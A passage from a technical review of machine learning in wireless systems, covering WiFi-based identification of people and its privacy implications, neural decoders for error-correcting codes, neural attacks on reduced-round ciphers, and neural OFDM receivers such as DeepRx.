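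Todt and colleagues also checked whether their network had learned to recognise the recording session instead of the person. They had recorded the empty room for 45 seconds before each participant came in. If the network relied on some feature of the session, it should have matched these recordings to the participant just before or just after. Its two best guesses included the expected participant only 2.3% of the time, so it probably wasn't relying on the session alone. None of the other identification results here includes such a check. The network still worked when people carried a backpack or walked faster, though it had trained only on normal walks.

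However, when Todt and colleagues trained the network on recordings from one antenna position and tested it on another, accuracy was mostly below 5%. The exception was a pair of antennas at the same spot but at different heights, where accuracy passed 25% in one of the two train-test directions. What the network had learned about a person's walk was tied to the path between the access point and one antenna. Each person took part for no more than an hour, so the experiment cannot show whether the network would recognise someone weeks later in other clothes. Todt and colleagues list long-term robustness as an open question. The network also always picks someone from its training set, so it cannot report that a person is a stranger.

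### How researchers split their data

Several recent papers treat such problems as a weakness of the whole field. *SoK* (2025), a security review of systems that identify people by CSI, found that researchers evaluated these systems inconsistently and often let test data leak into training. A subtle leak occurs when researchers select features or scale the data before splitting it into training and test sets, because information about the test recordings then influences the system. *The Universal Language of CSI* (2026) adds that most WiFi sensing studies still use a single dataset recorded under fixed settings, partly because public datasets come in incompatible formats.

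To avoid this problem, *SDP* (2026), a shared benchmark for wireless sensing, keeps all of a person's recordings in either the training set or the test set. *Differentially Private Feature Release for Wireless Sensing* (2025) keeps groups of related recordings together, and also reports tests that hold out all data from one environment or from two people. These splits usually produce lower scores, but ones closer to what a user in a new building could expect.

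A network that identifies a fixed set of people needs training examples of each person, so its data cannot be split by person. The equivalent test is to train it on data from one day or room and test it on data from another.

### Privacy and the sensing standard

Poor performance in new rooms limits many useful applications, but it offers only partial protection against surveillance, because an observer interested in one café can collect training data there. The attack that Todt and colleagues describe needs only a device within range, which transmits nothing and doesn't need the network's password. To label the data, the observer could use the hardware address of a person's phone on days when they carry it, then look for the same person on a day when they leave it at home. Todt and colleagues give the example of a state that wants to know who walked past on the way to a protest.

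Beamforming feedback is also easier to collect than CSI. Reading CSI from a WiFi card requires modified firmware, and Todt and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 6% of devices in use support it. More than half already supported beamforming feedback in 2023. A single eavesdropper can collect the reports of every device that answers the access point and so get several views of a room at once.

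Many researchers nevertheless describe WiFi sensing as good for privacy because it uses no cameras. Avola and colleagues call a system for identifying people "privacy-preserving". The claim makes sense in a bathroom where the alternative is a camera, but not for someone who never agreed to any sensor. People can notice and avoid a camera, but they can't tell by looking at a router whether someone is using it to track them.

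Feedback can also undermine security systems that rely on CSI. Some proposed systems authenticate a person or device by its effect on the channel, on the assumption that an attacker cannot access the victim's measurements. *Beamforming Feedback as a Novel Attack Surface for Wi-Fi Physical-Layer Security* (2026) derives a formula that reconstructs the CSI from the feedback of single-antenna devices, and uses the result to attack such systems.

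Each defence has a drawback. Todt and colleagues found that sending feedback less often hardly reduced accuracy. Adding noise to the training fields might hide people, but it would also make the beams less accurate and slow the network down. Encrypting the feedback would keep out anyone without the password, but it would require changing the standard and might leave existing devices incompatible.

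The engineers behind 802.11 have been working on 802.11bf, an extension that standardises WiFi sensing so that ordinary devices can support it. When KIT (2025) announced the results, it called for privacy safeguards in the standard, which was then still forthcoming. Todt and colleagues went further in their paper and suggested that the standard should either add effective protection or give up beamforming entirely.

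## Learning to decode error-correcting codes (2016 onward)

A network that identifies people by their walk chooses from a fixed list, which had 161 people in the largest study. A decoder chooses among far more messages. A block of k data bits can hold 2ᵏ different messages, and the error-correcting code turns each into its own codeword, the longer string of bits that the transmitter sends. For k = 16 there are 65,536 codewords, so a network can train on each one thousands of times, with fresh noise each time. For k = 1,000, or 125 bytes, there are about 10³⁰¹, so a trillion training examples would cover only about one codeword in 10²⁸⁹.

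A network for messages of ordinary length therefore has to learn a rule that also works for codewords outside its training set. Such rules exist for some codes. The Viterbi algorithm finds the most probable message for the 802.11a code while keeping only 64 candidates. For most other codes, even short ones, finding the most probable codeword (maximum-likelihood decoding) takes too much computation, according to *Leveraging Code Automorphisms for Improved Syndrome-Based Neural Decoding* (2026). Engineers use approximations instead, which a trained network might improve on.

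Most of the experiments simulate BPSK with Gaussian noise and no fading. Researchers usually quote the SNR per data bit, which allows a fair comparison between codes with different amounts of redundancy.

### Adding weights to an existing algorithm

Most of the codes in these experiments are linear, which means a string of bits is a codeword exactly when it passes every parity check in a list. Each check covers certain positions and passes if they contain an even number of ones. A code's name gives its length and number of data bits, so BCH(63,45) turns 45 data bits into 63 transmitted bits.

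Belief propagation is a standard algorithm that uses the checks to improve the soft bits. Suppose a check covers three bits, and the received signal gives the first a 90% probability of being 1 and the second an 80% probability. The third must be 1 if exactly one of the other two is 1, which has probability 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. The check therefore adds ln(0.26 / 0.74) = −1.05 to the third soft bit. A soft bit of +0.5, which weakly favours a 1, would become −0.55, which favours a 0. The algorithm then passes each bit's new value to the other checks that cover it, and repeats the process for several rounds.

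Adding soft values is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent. If two bits share two checks, the bits and checks form a loop, and evidence from one bit can travel around it and return to that bit as if it were new. BCH codes have many short loops, and belief propagation does poorly on them.

Nachmani, Be'ery and Burshtein (2016), in *Learning to Decode Linear Codes Using Deep Learning*, wrote out five rounds of belief propagation as a network with ten hidden layers and gave the messages adjustable weights. Training could then weaken the messages that loops make unreliable. With every weight set to 1, the network performs ordinary belief propagation.

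Nachmani and colleagues avoided the 2ᵏ problem by using a symmetry. With a linear code and this kind of noise, belief propagation has the same error rate for every codeword, and adding the weights preserves this. They could therefore train on noisy copies of the all-zero codeword alone, even though BCH(63,45) has 35 trillion codewords. Each training batch had 20 copies at each of six SNRs from 1 to 6 dB.

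On three BCH codes of 63 and 127 bits, the trained network reached the same bit error rate as belief propagation at an SNR up to 0.75 dB lower. A change to the loss function raised the best gain to 0.9 dB, and five trained rounds then matched 50 ordinary ones. Both methods remained well short of maximum-likelihood decoding on these codes. Nachmani and colleagues took their lists of parity checks from a public database and didn't try lists with fewer short loops, so such lists might have given some of the gain without training. *Leveraging Code Automorphisms* describes the gains from this approach as often modest.

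### Structured and random codes

Nachmani and colleagues gave their network the parity checks, so it didn't have to discover the code. In *On Deep Learning-Based Channel Decoding*, Gruber, Cammerer and colleagues (2017) tried plain networks that learned about the code only from examples. They argued that this could work at practical code lengths only if a network learned a decoding algorithm from a small share of the codewords, which would require the code to have some structure.

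To test the idea, they compared two codes that each turn 8 data bits into 16. One was a polar code, in which each transmitted bit is the exclusive-or of certain data bits, chosen by a regular recursive pattern. The other was a random code, whose codewords were picked at random but had to differ from each other in at least three positions. Each code had only 256 codewords, so they could compute the optimal decoder's error rate as a baseline.

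When the training set contained all 256 codewords, with new noise each time, networks could match the optimal bit error rate on both codes. A small network with layers of 128, 64 and 32 units came close to the optimum on the polar code after about 260,000 passes through the codewords, while the random code needed more passes or a larger network.

Gruber and colleagues then left some codewords out of the training set, in one test 20% of them. The network could decode unseen codewords of the polar code, although it no longer matched the optimal decoder. With the random code, it failed on almost every unseen codeword, and no learning method could have done much better, because 205 codewords picked at random give almost no information about the other 51.

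The success with the polar code was also limited. Kim and colleagues, whose own decoder came a year later, describe the performance on unseen codewords as poor even when training covered nearly 90% of all codewords. Larger networks lost the ability to decode unseen codewords, perhaps because they had enough capacity to memorise the training set. When network size and the amount of training were fixed, the ratio of the network's error rate to the optimal one grew exponentially with k but hardly depended on the length of the codewords.

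### Convolutional codes

In *Communication Algorithms via Deep Learning*, Kim, Jiang and colleagues (2018) chose a recurrent network, whose structure suits convolutional codes. A convolutional encoder applies the same rule at every step, using the current bit and a small memory. A recurrent network also applies the same operation at every step and passes a list of numbers from one step to the next. Their network had two recurrent layers, each reading the received values forwards and backwards. Reading in only one direction gave much worse results because later coded bits also contain evidence about an earlier data bit.

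The main code had a memory of two bits and sent two coded bits for each data bit. Kim and colleagues trained the network on 12,000 examples of 100 data bits each. They used the exact bit probabilities from an optimal decoder as labels, which reduced the number of examples needed, but training on the true bits gave the same final error rate. The network matched the optimal bit error rate at almost every SNR they tested.

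The network also matched the optimum on messages of 10,000 bits, a hundred times longer than any in its training set. Although there are 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ such messages, the encoder can take only eight different steps, because its two-bit memory has four states and each can receive a 0 or a 1. The training set contained 1.2 million examples of these steps. Once a network has learned how to weigh the evidence for them, it only has to repeat the operation more often to decode a longer message.

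Decoding becomes harder to learn as the encoder's memory grows. For a code with three memory bits, Kim and colleagues used a larger network and 48,000 examples of 500 bits. *On Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence-based Processing in Communications* (2019) reports roughly the performance of the Viterbi algorithm for all tested codes with up to six bits of memory, the amount in the 802.11a code, but a gap of several dB for codes with eight and ten. The researchers stopped training on the larger codes after about two days and thought more training might close the gap.

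With Gaussian noise and accurate soft bits, a neural network can at best match the Viterbi algorithm on the WiFi code, because Viterbi already finds the most probable message. The network also requires more computation. The number of multiplications in Kim and colleagues' network grows with the square of the number of hidden units, which was 200, while the classical decoders for their main code tracked only four states.

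A network can improve more on a standard decoder when the noise differs from what that decoder assumes. Kim and colleagues tested this with turbo codes, which combine two convolutional encoders and have no practical optimal decoder. They added occasional strong bursts to the noise, such as a radar might cause, and retrained their network on examples with bursts. At one burst strength, the network beat a standard turbo decoder with either of two established corrections for such noise. At other strengths, it performed nearly as well as the better of the two corrected decoders.

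### Building the parity checks into a transformer

A transformer normally lets every element of its input influence every other. *Error Correction Code Transformer* (Choukroun and Wolf, 2022) introduced a decoder, ECCT, with a mask that lets two bits influence each other directly only if some parity check covers both. ECCT also gets the code's structure through its input, which consists of the strength of each received value and the result of each parity check. It predicts which received values have the wrong sign.

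The true codeword passes every check, so the pattern of failed checks depends only on which bits the noise has flipped. Noisy copies of the all-zeros codeword are therefore enough for training, as in Nachmani and colleagues' method. Choukroun and Wolf trained most versions of their network on 128 million of these copies, with a separate network for each code.

On BCH(63,45) at 6 dB, 50 rounds of belief propagation left about 70 wrong bits in 100,000. The weighted version by Nachmani and colleagues left about 27, and a six-layer ECCT left fewer than 2. The gain was much smaller where belief propagation already works well, as it does on low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes, which newer versions of WiFi also use. Engineers design these codes for belief propagation, and each check covers few bits. On a 49-bit LDPC code at 4 dB, a ten-layer ECCT reduced the number of wrong bits from about 197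 to 126 in 100,000.

Choukroun and Wolf also trained the network without the mask, so that it had to learn which bits are related. The mask lowered the training loss by 66 to 76% on the three codes they tested, which they attributed to the difficulty a transformer may have in learning the code by itself. Both versions received the results of the parity checks, so neither had to learn the code from examples alone. In *A Foundation Model for Error Correction Codes*, Choukroun and Wolf (2024) later trained one model on several codes and applied it to a code outside the training set.

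### Neural and classical decoders in 2026

Belief propagation is a weak baseline for many of these codes. Polar codes have better decoders, the best known of which is successive cancellation. It decides the bits one at a time, and its basic form can't revise an early mistake. Engineers therefore use a version that keeps a list of the most probable partial messages and chooses among them at the end.

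Ordered statistics decoding suits short codes of any kind. As *On the Design and Performance of Machine Learning Based Error Correcting Decoders* (2024) explains, the decoder sorts the received bits by reliability and takes the k most reliable ones that together determine a codeword. It encodes these to get a first candidate, then flips a few of them and encodes again to get others. It picks the candidate closest to the received signal. With k = 32 and up to three flips, there are 5,489 candidates.

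In *Beam Search for Error-Correcting Codes via Conditional Diffusion*, Aharoni and Pfister (2026) compared both methods with neural decoders, including their own. Their network receives the noisy signal and a partly filled-in codeword, and predicts the missing bits. At first all the bits are missing. If the first prediction passes every parity check, the decoder stops. If not, it tries both values of the bit with the least certain prediction, discards candidates that fail a check, and continues with the most probable ones.

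The table shows results for a polar code with 32 data bits and 64 transmitted bits, at 4 dB. CrossMPT (2025) is a transformer decoder that also uses the parity checks, and SB-ECC (2026) removes the noise in many small steps.

| Decoder | Type | Wrong bits in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Belief propagation, 50 rounds | classical | 137 |
| Successive cancellation, list of 4 | classical | 28 |
| ECCT | neural | 9.2 |
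| CrossMPT | neural | 5.5 |
| Successive cancellation, list of 16 | classical | 5.2 |
| SB-ECC | neural | 4.2 |
| Beam search, up to 64 candidates | neural with search | 3.6 |
| Successive cancellation, list of 64 | classical | 3.6 |
| Ordered statistics, up to 3 flips | classical | 3.4 |

On this code, four years of work reduced the neural decoders' errors by about 60% and brought them level with a strong classical decoder. Aharoni and Pfister's method also had the lowest error rate in all 42 comparisons with belief propagation and other neural decoders, which covered 14 codes but left out list decoding and ordered statistics. On a polar code with 128 transmitted bits, their decoder still did worse than successive cancellation with a list of 32, even when it could keep 2,048 candidates. It also did worse than maximum-likelihood decoding on a 128-bit LDPC code designed for spacecraft.

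Part of the improvement comes from the search. When Aharoni and Pfister kept the search but replaced the network with belief propagation, the decoder beat SB-ECC and came close to the full method on the spacecraft code. The same replacement worked poorly on the 128-bit polar code, so the network's predictions mattered much more there.

Longer codes remain difficult for transformers. *Scalable Mamba-Based Message-Passing Neural Decoder for Error-Correcting Codes* (2026) reports a case in which ECCT and CrossMPT both did substantially worse than five rounds of belief propagation. The paper's decoder, which does not compare every pair of elements as a transformer does, performed almost as well as 50 rounds.

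Speed is another obstacle. On a graphics processor, Aharoni and Pfister's decoder took an estimated average of 9.3 milliseconds to decode one 128-bit codeword at 4 dB and 47 milliseconds at 2.5 dB, where it had to search more often. An 802.11a symbol with up to 288 coded bits arrives every 4 microseconds. The tests also leave out the rest of the receiver. Zheng, Jiang and Dai (2026), who train one network to correct for the channel and decode the bits, note in *FM-Receiver* that neural decoders usually assume perfect soft bits.

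### Encryption as a limit on learning

Kim and colleagues' network could handle 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible messages because the code applies one simple rule repeatedly. A random list of codewords has no such rule, so a network must be trained on every codeword. That is easy with 8 data bits, which give 256 codewords, but 30 bits give about a billion, and each further bit doubles the number.

A short rule is not always learnable either. It takes only a short rule to compute the parity of a string, which is whether it has an odd or even number of ones. Yet *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) notes that standard training fails on parity once the string is moderately long. Changing any one bit changes the answer, so a network that takes all but one of the bits into account still does no better than guessing on random strings. Training works by small improvements, and here a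 nearly correct rule is no improvement over guessing. The paper adds that a specially constructed network can learn any parity, so the problem is with ordinary training. Nachmani and colleagues and Choukroun and Wolf avoided this problem by giving their networks the parity checks.

Encryption designers create the same obstacle on purpose. AES, the cipher WPA2 normally uses, is a short public procedure, and with a fixed key it always turns the same input block into the same output block. But every output bit depends on every bit of the input and the key, and changing any one of those bits changes about half the output. A key with one wrong bit is therefore as useless as a random one. An error-correcting code, by contrast, is designed to let a receiver recover the message from a signal that is only roughly right.

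Cryptographers state the goal of encryption as a game. An attacker chooses two messages, receives the encryption of one of them and has to guess which it was. The encryption is secure in this sense if no feasible method, including training a neural network, guesses correctly noticeably more than 50% of the time. Nobody has proved that AES is secure, but cryptographers assume it is because decades of attacks have failed.

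Some encryption relies on decoding being hard. In learning parity with noise (LPN), an attacker sees many parities of a secret string, some of them wrong, and has to find the string. *Practically Solving LPN in High Noise Regimes Faster Using Neural Networks* (2023) explains that this is the same as decoding a random linear code. Such a code has a compact description, unlike Gruber and colleagues' random list, but researchers conjecture that no fast method can decode it. The paper uses neural networks to solve some very noisy cases faster.

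Researchers have also trained networks directly on ciphertext, with the clearest successes on weakened ciphers. A block cipher repeats a simple scrambling step, called a round, many times, and attacks on versions with fewer rounds show how much security margin the full cipher has. *A Quantization-Aware Training Based Lightweight Method for Neural Distinguishers* (2026) summarises work from 2019 in which Gohr trained networks on pairs of ciphertexts from Speck32/64, a small cipher with 22 rounds. After seven rounds, the networks could still tell whether the two original messages differed in a particular way, which helped Gohr recover key material from an 11-round version.

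Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Deep Learning-Based Rotational-XOR Attacks on Lightweight Block Ciphers*, reached 14 of the 32 rounds of Simon32/64 and 17 of the 32 rounds of Simeck32/64, two or three more than earlier networks. Both ciphers work on 32-bit blocks, compared with 128-bit blocks for AES. The key-recovery attack on Simeck also assumes that the attacker can get encryptions under several related keys, which someone recording a neighbour's WiFi cannot do.

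*Empirical Ciphertext Distinguishability Testing of KEMs and Hybrid Encryption via Deep Learning* (2026) tested complete schemes with several kinds of network. The networks did no better than guessing on RSA-OAEP, a long-established public-key scheme. They also failed on ML-KEM and HQC, two newer schemes meant to resist quantum computers, where accuracy stayed close to 50%. These results only rule out patterns that these networks could find with the data they had, but they agree with what the schemes' designers intended.

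In the same study, some networks distinguished AES encryptions of all-zero messages from those of random messages with more than 99% accuracy. The paper attributes this to repeated use of the counter or starting value that AES needs for each message. When these values repeat, all-zero messages produce only a small set of ciphertexts, which a network can learn to recognise. A standard statistical test missed the repetition because the bytes within each ciphertext still looked random. The flaw was in how the experiment used AES, and equipment avoids it by never repeating a counter under the same key.

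## Neural networks in place of the receiver (2017 onward)

Before a neural code decoder can run, the receiver has to measure the channel, equalise the received values and convert them into soft bits. From 2017, researchers also trained networks to do these steps, and some went on to replace the entire receiver. Nearly all reported gains, but the size of a gain depends heavily on which classical receiver they chose for comparison.

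### Training both ends of a link

*An Introduction to Deep Learning for the Physical Layer* (O'Shea and Hoydis, 2017) replaced the transmitter as well as the receiver with neural networks. It treated the whole link as an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input after passing it through a restricted middle stage. That stage is usually small, so the network has to compress the input, but here it is a noisy channel, so the network has to add redundancy.

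Their main example sends four bits, so there are 16 possible messages. The transmitter's input is a list of 16 numbers, with a 1 in the position of the chosen message and zeros elsewhere. Two layers turn this into seven real numbers, and a further step scales them to a fixed energy. The simulated channel adds Gaussian noise. At the receiver, two more layers convert the seven noisy numbers into a probability for each message. Training adjusts the transmitter and receiver together to lower the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the message sent. The network gets no information about existing modulations or codes.

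O'Shea and Hoydis compared the trained link with BPSK using the Hamming (7,4) code, which turns four bits into seven. With only 791 weights, the trained link lost as few messages as the Hamming code did with maximum-likelihood decoding. A smaller version, which sent two bits as two numbers, learned the QPSK constellation, rotated by an arbitrary angle. A larger one, which sent eight bits as eight numbers, lost fewer messages than uncoded BPSK, but O'Shea and Hoydis note that a fair test would have included a code.

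They also trained two links that interfere with each other, where the best signals to send are unknown. At a block error rate of one in a thousand, the trained links needed 0.7 to 1 dB less power than uncoded QAM transmitters that took turns sending.

This design has one input and one output for every possible message, so it works only for very short messages. Feeding in the bits separately shortens the input, but O'Shea and Hoydis still expected large message sets to be difficult. The trained receiver also works only with the transmitter trained alongside it, so it cannot receive WiFi or any other existing signal.

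O'Shea and Hoydis did not expect deep learning to add much where standard mathematical models capture the real effects. Engineers design radio signals so that simple algorithms can detect them, and many of those algorithms are provably optimal under these models. The two researchers saw more promise in effects the models describe poorly, such as amplifier distortion, and in optimising all the steps of a receiver together.

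### Recovering ordinary OFDM signals

Ye, Li and Juang (2017), in *Power of Deep Learning for Channel Estimation and Signal Detection in OFDM*, kept the standard transmitter and replaced only part of the receiver. Their simulated signal had 64 subcarriers and a 16-sample prefix, as in 802.11a, and carried QPSK. Each frame began with a symbol containing pilots, and the channel stayed constant throughout the frame. The network's input was 256 real numbers, the I and Q parts of the pilot symbol and one data symbol. It had three hidden layers, of 500, 250 and 120 units, and output 16 bits. A data symbol holds 128 bits, so a complete receiver needs eight such networks.

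They compared it with two standard ways to estimate the channel. Least squares (LS) divides each received pilot by the one sent, as an 802.11a receiver does with the preamble. Minimum mean-square error (MMSE) estimation reduces the noise in the estimate by also using the channel's long-run statistics, such as how closely the gains of neighbouring subcarriers agree. With 64 pilots, MMSE had the lowest bit error rate (BER), the network was comparable and LS was much worse. With 8 pilots, both classical methods stopped improving above an SNR of 10 dB, while the network's BER kept falling.

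Echoes in this channel could arrive up to 16 samples late, so eight pilots were too few to determine the channel on their own. Ye and colleagues attribute the network's advantage to having learned in training what the simulated urban channels tend to look like. The network also received the data symbol, which a pilot-based estimator ignores, and this may have helped.

In one further test, the transmitter left out the cyclic prefix, and in another it clipped the signal's peaks, as some transmitters do to reduce the demands on the amplifier. The network did better than MMSE at high SNR in both. MMSE is a strong baseline for an intact OFDM signal but a weak one without the prefix, because it relies on the formula of one gain per subcarrier, which requires the prefix.

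*Deep-Waveform* (Zhao, Vuran and colleagues, 2018) also replaced the Fourier transform with a neural network. Each output of a Fourier transform is a weighted sum of the input samples, with fixed complex weights, so one layer of a network can represent the transform exactly. Zhao and colleagues trained the weights instead of fixing them, and used a network that multiplies complex numbers directly. Most networks treat I and Q as unrelated real numbers and have to learn from examples how a rotation mixes them.

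A learned transform can also use the cyclic prefix, which an ordinary receiver discards. In 802.11a, a receiver that made full use of the prefix would collect 25% more signal energy, a gain of about 1 dB at most. In simulated fading channels, Deep-Waveform outperformed receivers with ideal and approximate linear MMSE (LMMSE) channel estimation, as well as a conventional technique that exploits the prefix. The LMMSE receivers are strong baselines for channel estimation, but they don't use the prefix, so part of the network's advantage over them probably comes from the extra samples. The network still relied on other processing to find the start of each symbol, and the tests didn't include error-correcting codes.

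### From samples straight to information bits

In *DeepReceiver*, Zheng, Chen and Yang (2020) trained a single network to do everything from fine timing to decoding. In the main test, a simulated transmitter encoded 32 random bits with the Hamming (7,4) code and sent the resulting 56 bits by BPSK, at eight samples per bit. The network took the 448 IQ samples as input and output the 32 original bits.

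DeepReceiver has 32 yes-or-no outputs that share one convolutional network, rather than one output per possible message. Its 1.8 million training signals cover at most 0.04% of the possible messages. This small share makes the task look harder than it is, because the Hamming code encodes four bits at a time, so each block has only 16 codewords.

The network came very close to ideal maximum-likelihood decoding in Gaussian noise. Its bit error rate also stayed close to that level when the transmitter's and receiver's oscillators were slightly mismatched or the signal's in-phase and quadrature components had different strengths.

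Most of DeepReceiver's large gains are over receivers that make hard decisions before decoding. These are a weak baseline because they discard the soft information about how certain each bit is. In fading channels, DeepReceiver was compared with three adaptive equalisers, also followed by hard decisions. In the interference tests, the classical receiver could not remove the interference. When the interfering tone was more than ten times as strong as the signal, the classical receiver did little better than guessing, while DeepReceiver still recovered much of the data. DeepReceiver did worst when the tone and the signal were about equally strong. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this is because a strong tone is easier to estimate and subtract.

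They also trained one network on six combinations of modulation (BPSK, QPSK or 16-QAM) and code, without telling it which one a signal used. It had a much lower BER than a hard-decision receiver that was given this information. But each recording contained exactly one 30-bit message, and the recording's length, from 144 to 720 samples, was different for each combination. A receiver of live signals would first have to find where a message starts and ends. All these tests were simulations, and the messages were far shorter than the 800 bits of the "Ode to Joy" packet.

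### How DeepRx works

*DeepRx* (Honkala, Korpi and Huttunen, 2020) replaces everything between the Fourier transform and the code decoder with a neural network. The design came from Nokia Bell Labs and has influenced many later ones. It receives 5G signals, which use OFDM like WiFi but spread the pilots differently. Data travels in slots of about a millisecond, each made up of 14 OFDM symbols, and only one or two of those symbols contain pilots. DeepRx processes a whole slot at once, as a grid of 14 symbols by 312 subcarriers.

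For each cell of the grid, the network's input is the value received at each of two antennas, the pilot sent in that cell (or zero if the cell carries data), and a rough channel estimate for each antenna. The estimate is the received value times the complex conjugate of the pilot, which is the same as dividing by the pilot because pilots have magnitude 1. This makes five complex numbers, or ten real ones, per cell, and 43,680 real numbers per slot. The network could compute the rough estimates itself, but supplying them makes training faster.

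DeepRx starts with a convolutional layer that slides filters of three symbols by three subcarriers over the grid and produces 64 numbers per cell. Eleven residual blocks follow, each of which computes a correction and adds it to its own input. In the middle blocks, the number of values per cell rises to 256, and the filters take their inputs from cells further apart, so that information from a pilot can reach distant data. Because DeepRx has to recover separate bits for every cell, it keeps the grid at full size throughout, whereas image networks often shrink it. The network has about 1.2 million weights.

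The last layer produces eight numbers per cell, one for each bit of 256-QAM, the densest constellation the design supports. For sparser constellations, the receiver ignores the unused outputs. This works because 5G nests its bit labels. The first two bits give the quadrant of the complex plane, the next two give the quadrant within that quadrant, and so on. Each output therefore has the same meaning in every constellation that uses it.

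**Loss.** The formula p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᴸ) converts each output L into a probability that the bit is 1. The loss is the cross-entropy between p and the bit sent, averaged over all the data bits in the grid.

Minimising this loss produces soft bits for the following reason. Suppose that, given everything in the received grid, a certain bit is 1 with probability q. The average loss on that bit is then

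−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

and its slope with respect to p is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)). The slope is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so the loss is lowest at p = q. For q = 0.9, an output of 0.9 costs 0.33 on average, an overconfident 0.99 costs 0.47 and a non-committal 0.5 costs 0.69. At that point L = ln(q / (1 − q)). Coded bits are 0 and 1 about equally often, which makes this the same as the log-likelihood ratio that a code decoder expects.

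A real network only approximates the minimum, and nobody can compute the ideal soft bits for realistic channels. Honkala and colleagues therefore tested the outputs indirectly, by passing them to a standard 5G decoder and counting the remaining errors.

### What DeepRx learned

Honkala and colleagues used only simulated data. They trained the network on six standard channel models and tested it on four others, so it could not succeed by memorising the test channels. They compared it with two classical receivers. Both used an LMMSE equaliser, which divides the received signal by the channel gain but corrects weak subcarriers less, to avoid amplifying their noise. The practical receiver estimated the channel by LS at the pilots and interpolated between them, while the ideal one was given the true channel.

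After code decoding, DeepRx needed about 2 dB less SNR than the practical receiver with two pilot symbols and matched the ideal receiver. The table gives the errors before code decoding for 16-QAM at SNRs of 15 to 20 dB. It also includes a restricted network of the same size, which estimated the channel from pilots alone and then processed one data symbol at a time.

| Receiver | Wrong bits in 10,000, one pilot symbol | Wrong bits in 10,000, two pilot symbols |
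|---|---|---|
| Practical LMMSE | 1,100 | 26 |
| Restricted network | 700 | 12.9 |
| DeepRx | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| LMMSE with known channel | 4.5 | 4.8 |

The restricted network did only moderately better than the practical receiver, so most of DeepRx's advantage comes from using the data symbols to track the channel. The receiver doesn't know which points the transmitter sent, but it knows the constellation. If all the received points in one area of the grid are rotated 10 degrees from their usual positions, the channel probably rotated them.

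Honkala and colleagues tested this explanation by filling each quarter of the grid with copies of a single symbol. With QPSK, DeepRx did only slightly worse. With 16-QAM, it got about 0.9% of the two bits that give the quadrant wrong, but 34% of the other two. In 16-QAM, a low-amplitude point received over a strong channel looks like a high-amplitude one received over a weak channel. DeepRx apparently estimated the channel's strength from the mixture of nearby points, which the copies removed. The restricted network, which never compares data symbols, did better on this test. Real traffic rarely has such long repeats, since compression and encryption make the bits look random.

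Classical receivers can use data symbols in the same way. An iterative receiver guesses the data, treats the guesses as extra pilots, re-estimates the channel and repeats. Honkala and colleagues built a simple one and compared it with DeepRx on an artificial channel that only rotates the whole slot by one random angle. Both receivers estimated the rotation almost perfectly. The team did not test an iterative receiver on the realistic channels, so the 2 dB gain is over a common classical design and may be smaller against the best one.

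With interference from a neighbouring cell, DeepRx outperformed even the receiver that knew the true channel, by 2 dB after decoding. The same caution applies here, because that receiver treated the interference as ordinary noise. The researchers say a standard technique for rejecting interference would probably narrow the gap.

### One network or several

Dividing a receiver into blocks lets engineers test and replace each one separately, but each block is then optimized for its own goal. The most accurate channel estimate does not always lead to the fewest wrong bits, and an error in one block affects all the later ones. *Deep Learning for Joint Channel Estimation and Signal Detection in OFDM Systems* (Yi and Zhong, 2020) kept the division but used two networks. The first fills in the channel gains between pilots, and the second uses those gains to recover the transmitted signal. Both did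 better than conventional methods in the paper's experiments.

*Has The Physical Layer Matured?* (Shafi, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review whose authors mostly work for companies such as Qualcomm, NVIDIA, Samsung and Nokia, sorts neural receivers into four levels of integration. The table's examples for levels 2 to 4 are the systems described above.

| Level | What the networks replace | Example |
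|---|---|---|
| 1 | One block | A network that refines LS channel estimates |
| 2 | Several blocks, each with its own network | Yi and Zhong |
| 3 | Several blocks, with one network for all of them | DeepRx |
| 4 | The whole receiver | DeepReceiver |

Level 1 is the easiest to adopt because the other blocks stay the same. Level 4 could in principle perform best, but according to Shafi and colleagues it is hard to interpret, to verify and to make work with other equipment. It may also fail when conditions differ from those in training. Engineers can analyse how a classical receiver will behave under a stated channel model, but they have no comparable method for a network in unfamiliar conditions.

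DeepRx supports the case for integration, since it made a third as many errors as the restricted network with two pilot symbols and far fewer with one. But the iterative receiver also combines channel estimation with detection, without learning. O'Shea and Hoydis acknowledge that jointly optimising classical blocks also brings gains, though the resulting systems are unwieldy and need a lot of computation. A neural network may therefore be useful mainly as a convenient way to get the benefits of joint processing, which classical methods can also provide.

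O'Shea and Hoydis also tried a compromise, the radio transformer network (unrelated to the transformers in language models). One network estimates the settings of a correction filter, a fixed formula applies the filter to the received signal, and a second network recovers the message. On a simulated channel with three paths, their plain autoencoder struggled to match a classical scheme that needs no channel estimate, while the version with the filter outperformed that scheme. The difference between the two autoencoders shrank with larger networks and longer training. Building in the known physics mainly reduced the training needed, since a large enough network could learn the correction itself.

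### When a classical receiver is already good enough

If the mathematical model of the channel is accurate, classical blocks leave little room for improvement. Shafi and colleagues make this point using drive-test measurements of 5G cells with strong signals. After allowing for control messages and other overhead, they found that the cells operated close to theoretical capacity. They recommend keeping classical methods where the models work well and using learned components elsewhere.

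The usual methods have trouble with fast movement, for example, because the channel changes between pilots. Shafi and colleagues compare receivers by the SNR at which 10% of blocks fail. A receiver with LS channel estimates needed 4.1 dB at 10 metres per second and 5.9 dB at 50. At 100 metres per second, extra signal power no longer removed its errors. The SNR the neural receiver needed rose by less than 0.3 dB over the whole range of speeds.

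In *Low-Complexity OFDM Deep Neural Receivers*, Gupta, Dizdar and colleagues (2025) report that neural receivers generally have a 2 to 3 dB advantage over LS channel estimation, the weaker of the two common methods, when pilots are scarce. They also tested LMMSE estimation, which worked well with two pilot symbols up to medium speeds but became much worse at high speeds, especially with one pilot symbol. The case for a neural receiver is therefore stronger for fast-moving devices, such as a phone on a train, than for stationary ones.

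Designers can also use a better receiver to send fewer pilots and more data. One method adds the pilots on top of the data, so that each cell carries

x = √α p + √(1 − α) s

where p is the pilot, s the data symbol and α the share of power given to the pilot. Simple linear receivers cannot separate the two well, but a neural receiver can learn to. In an example with QPSK that Shafi and colleagues give, this combination reached 10% block errors at about 3.1 dB. A classical receiver with separate pilots needed 6.3 dB with LS estimates, or 3.3 dB if it knew the true channel.

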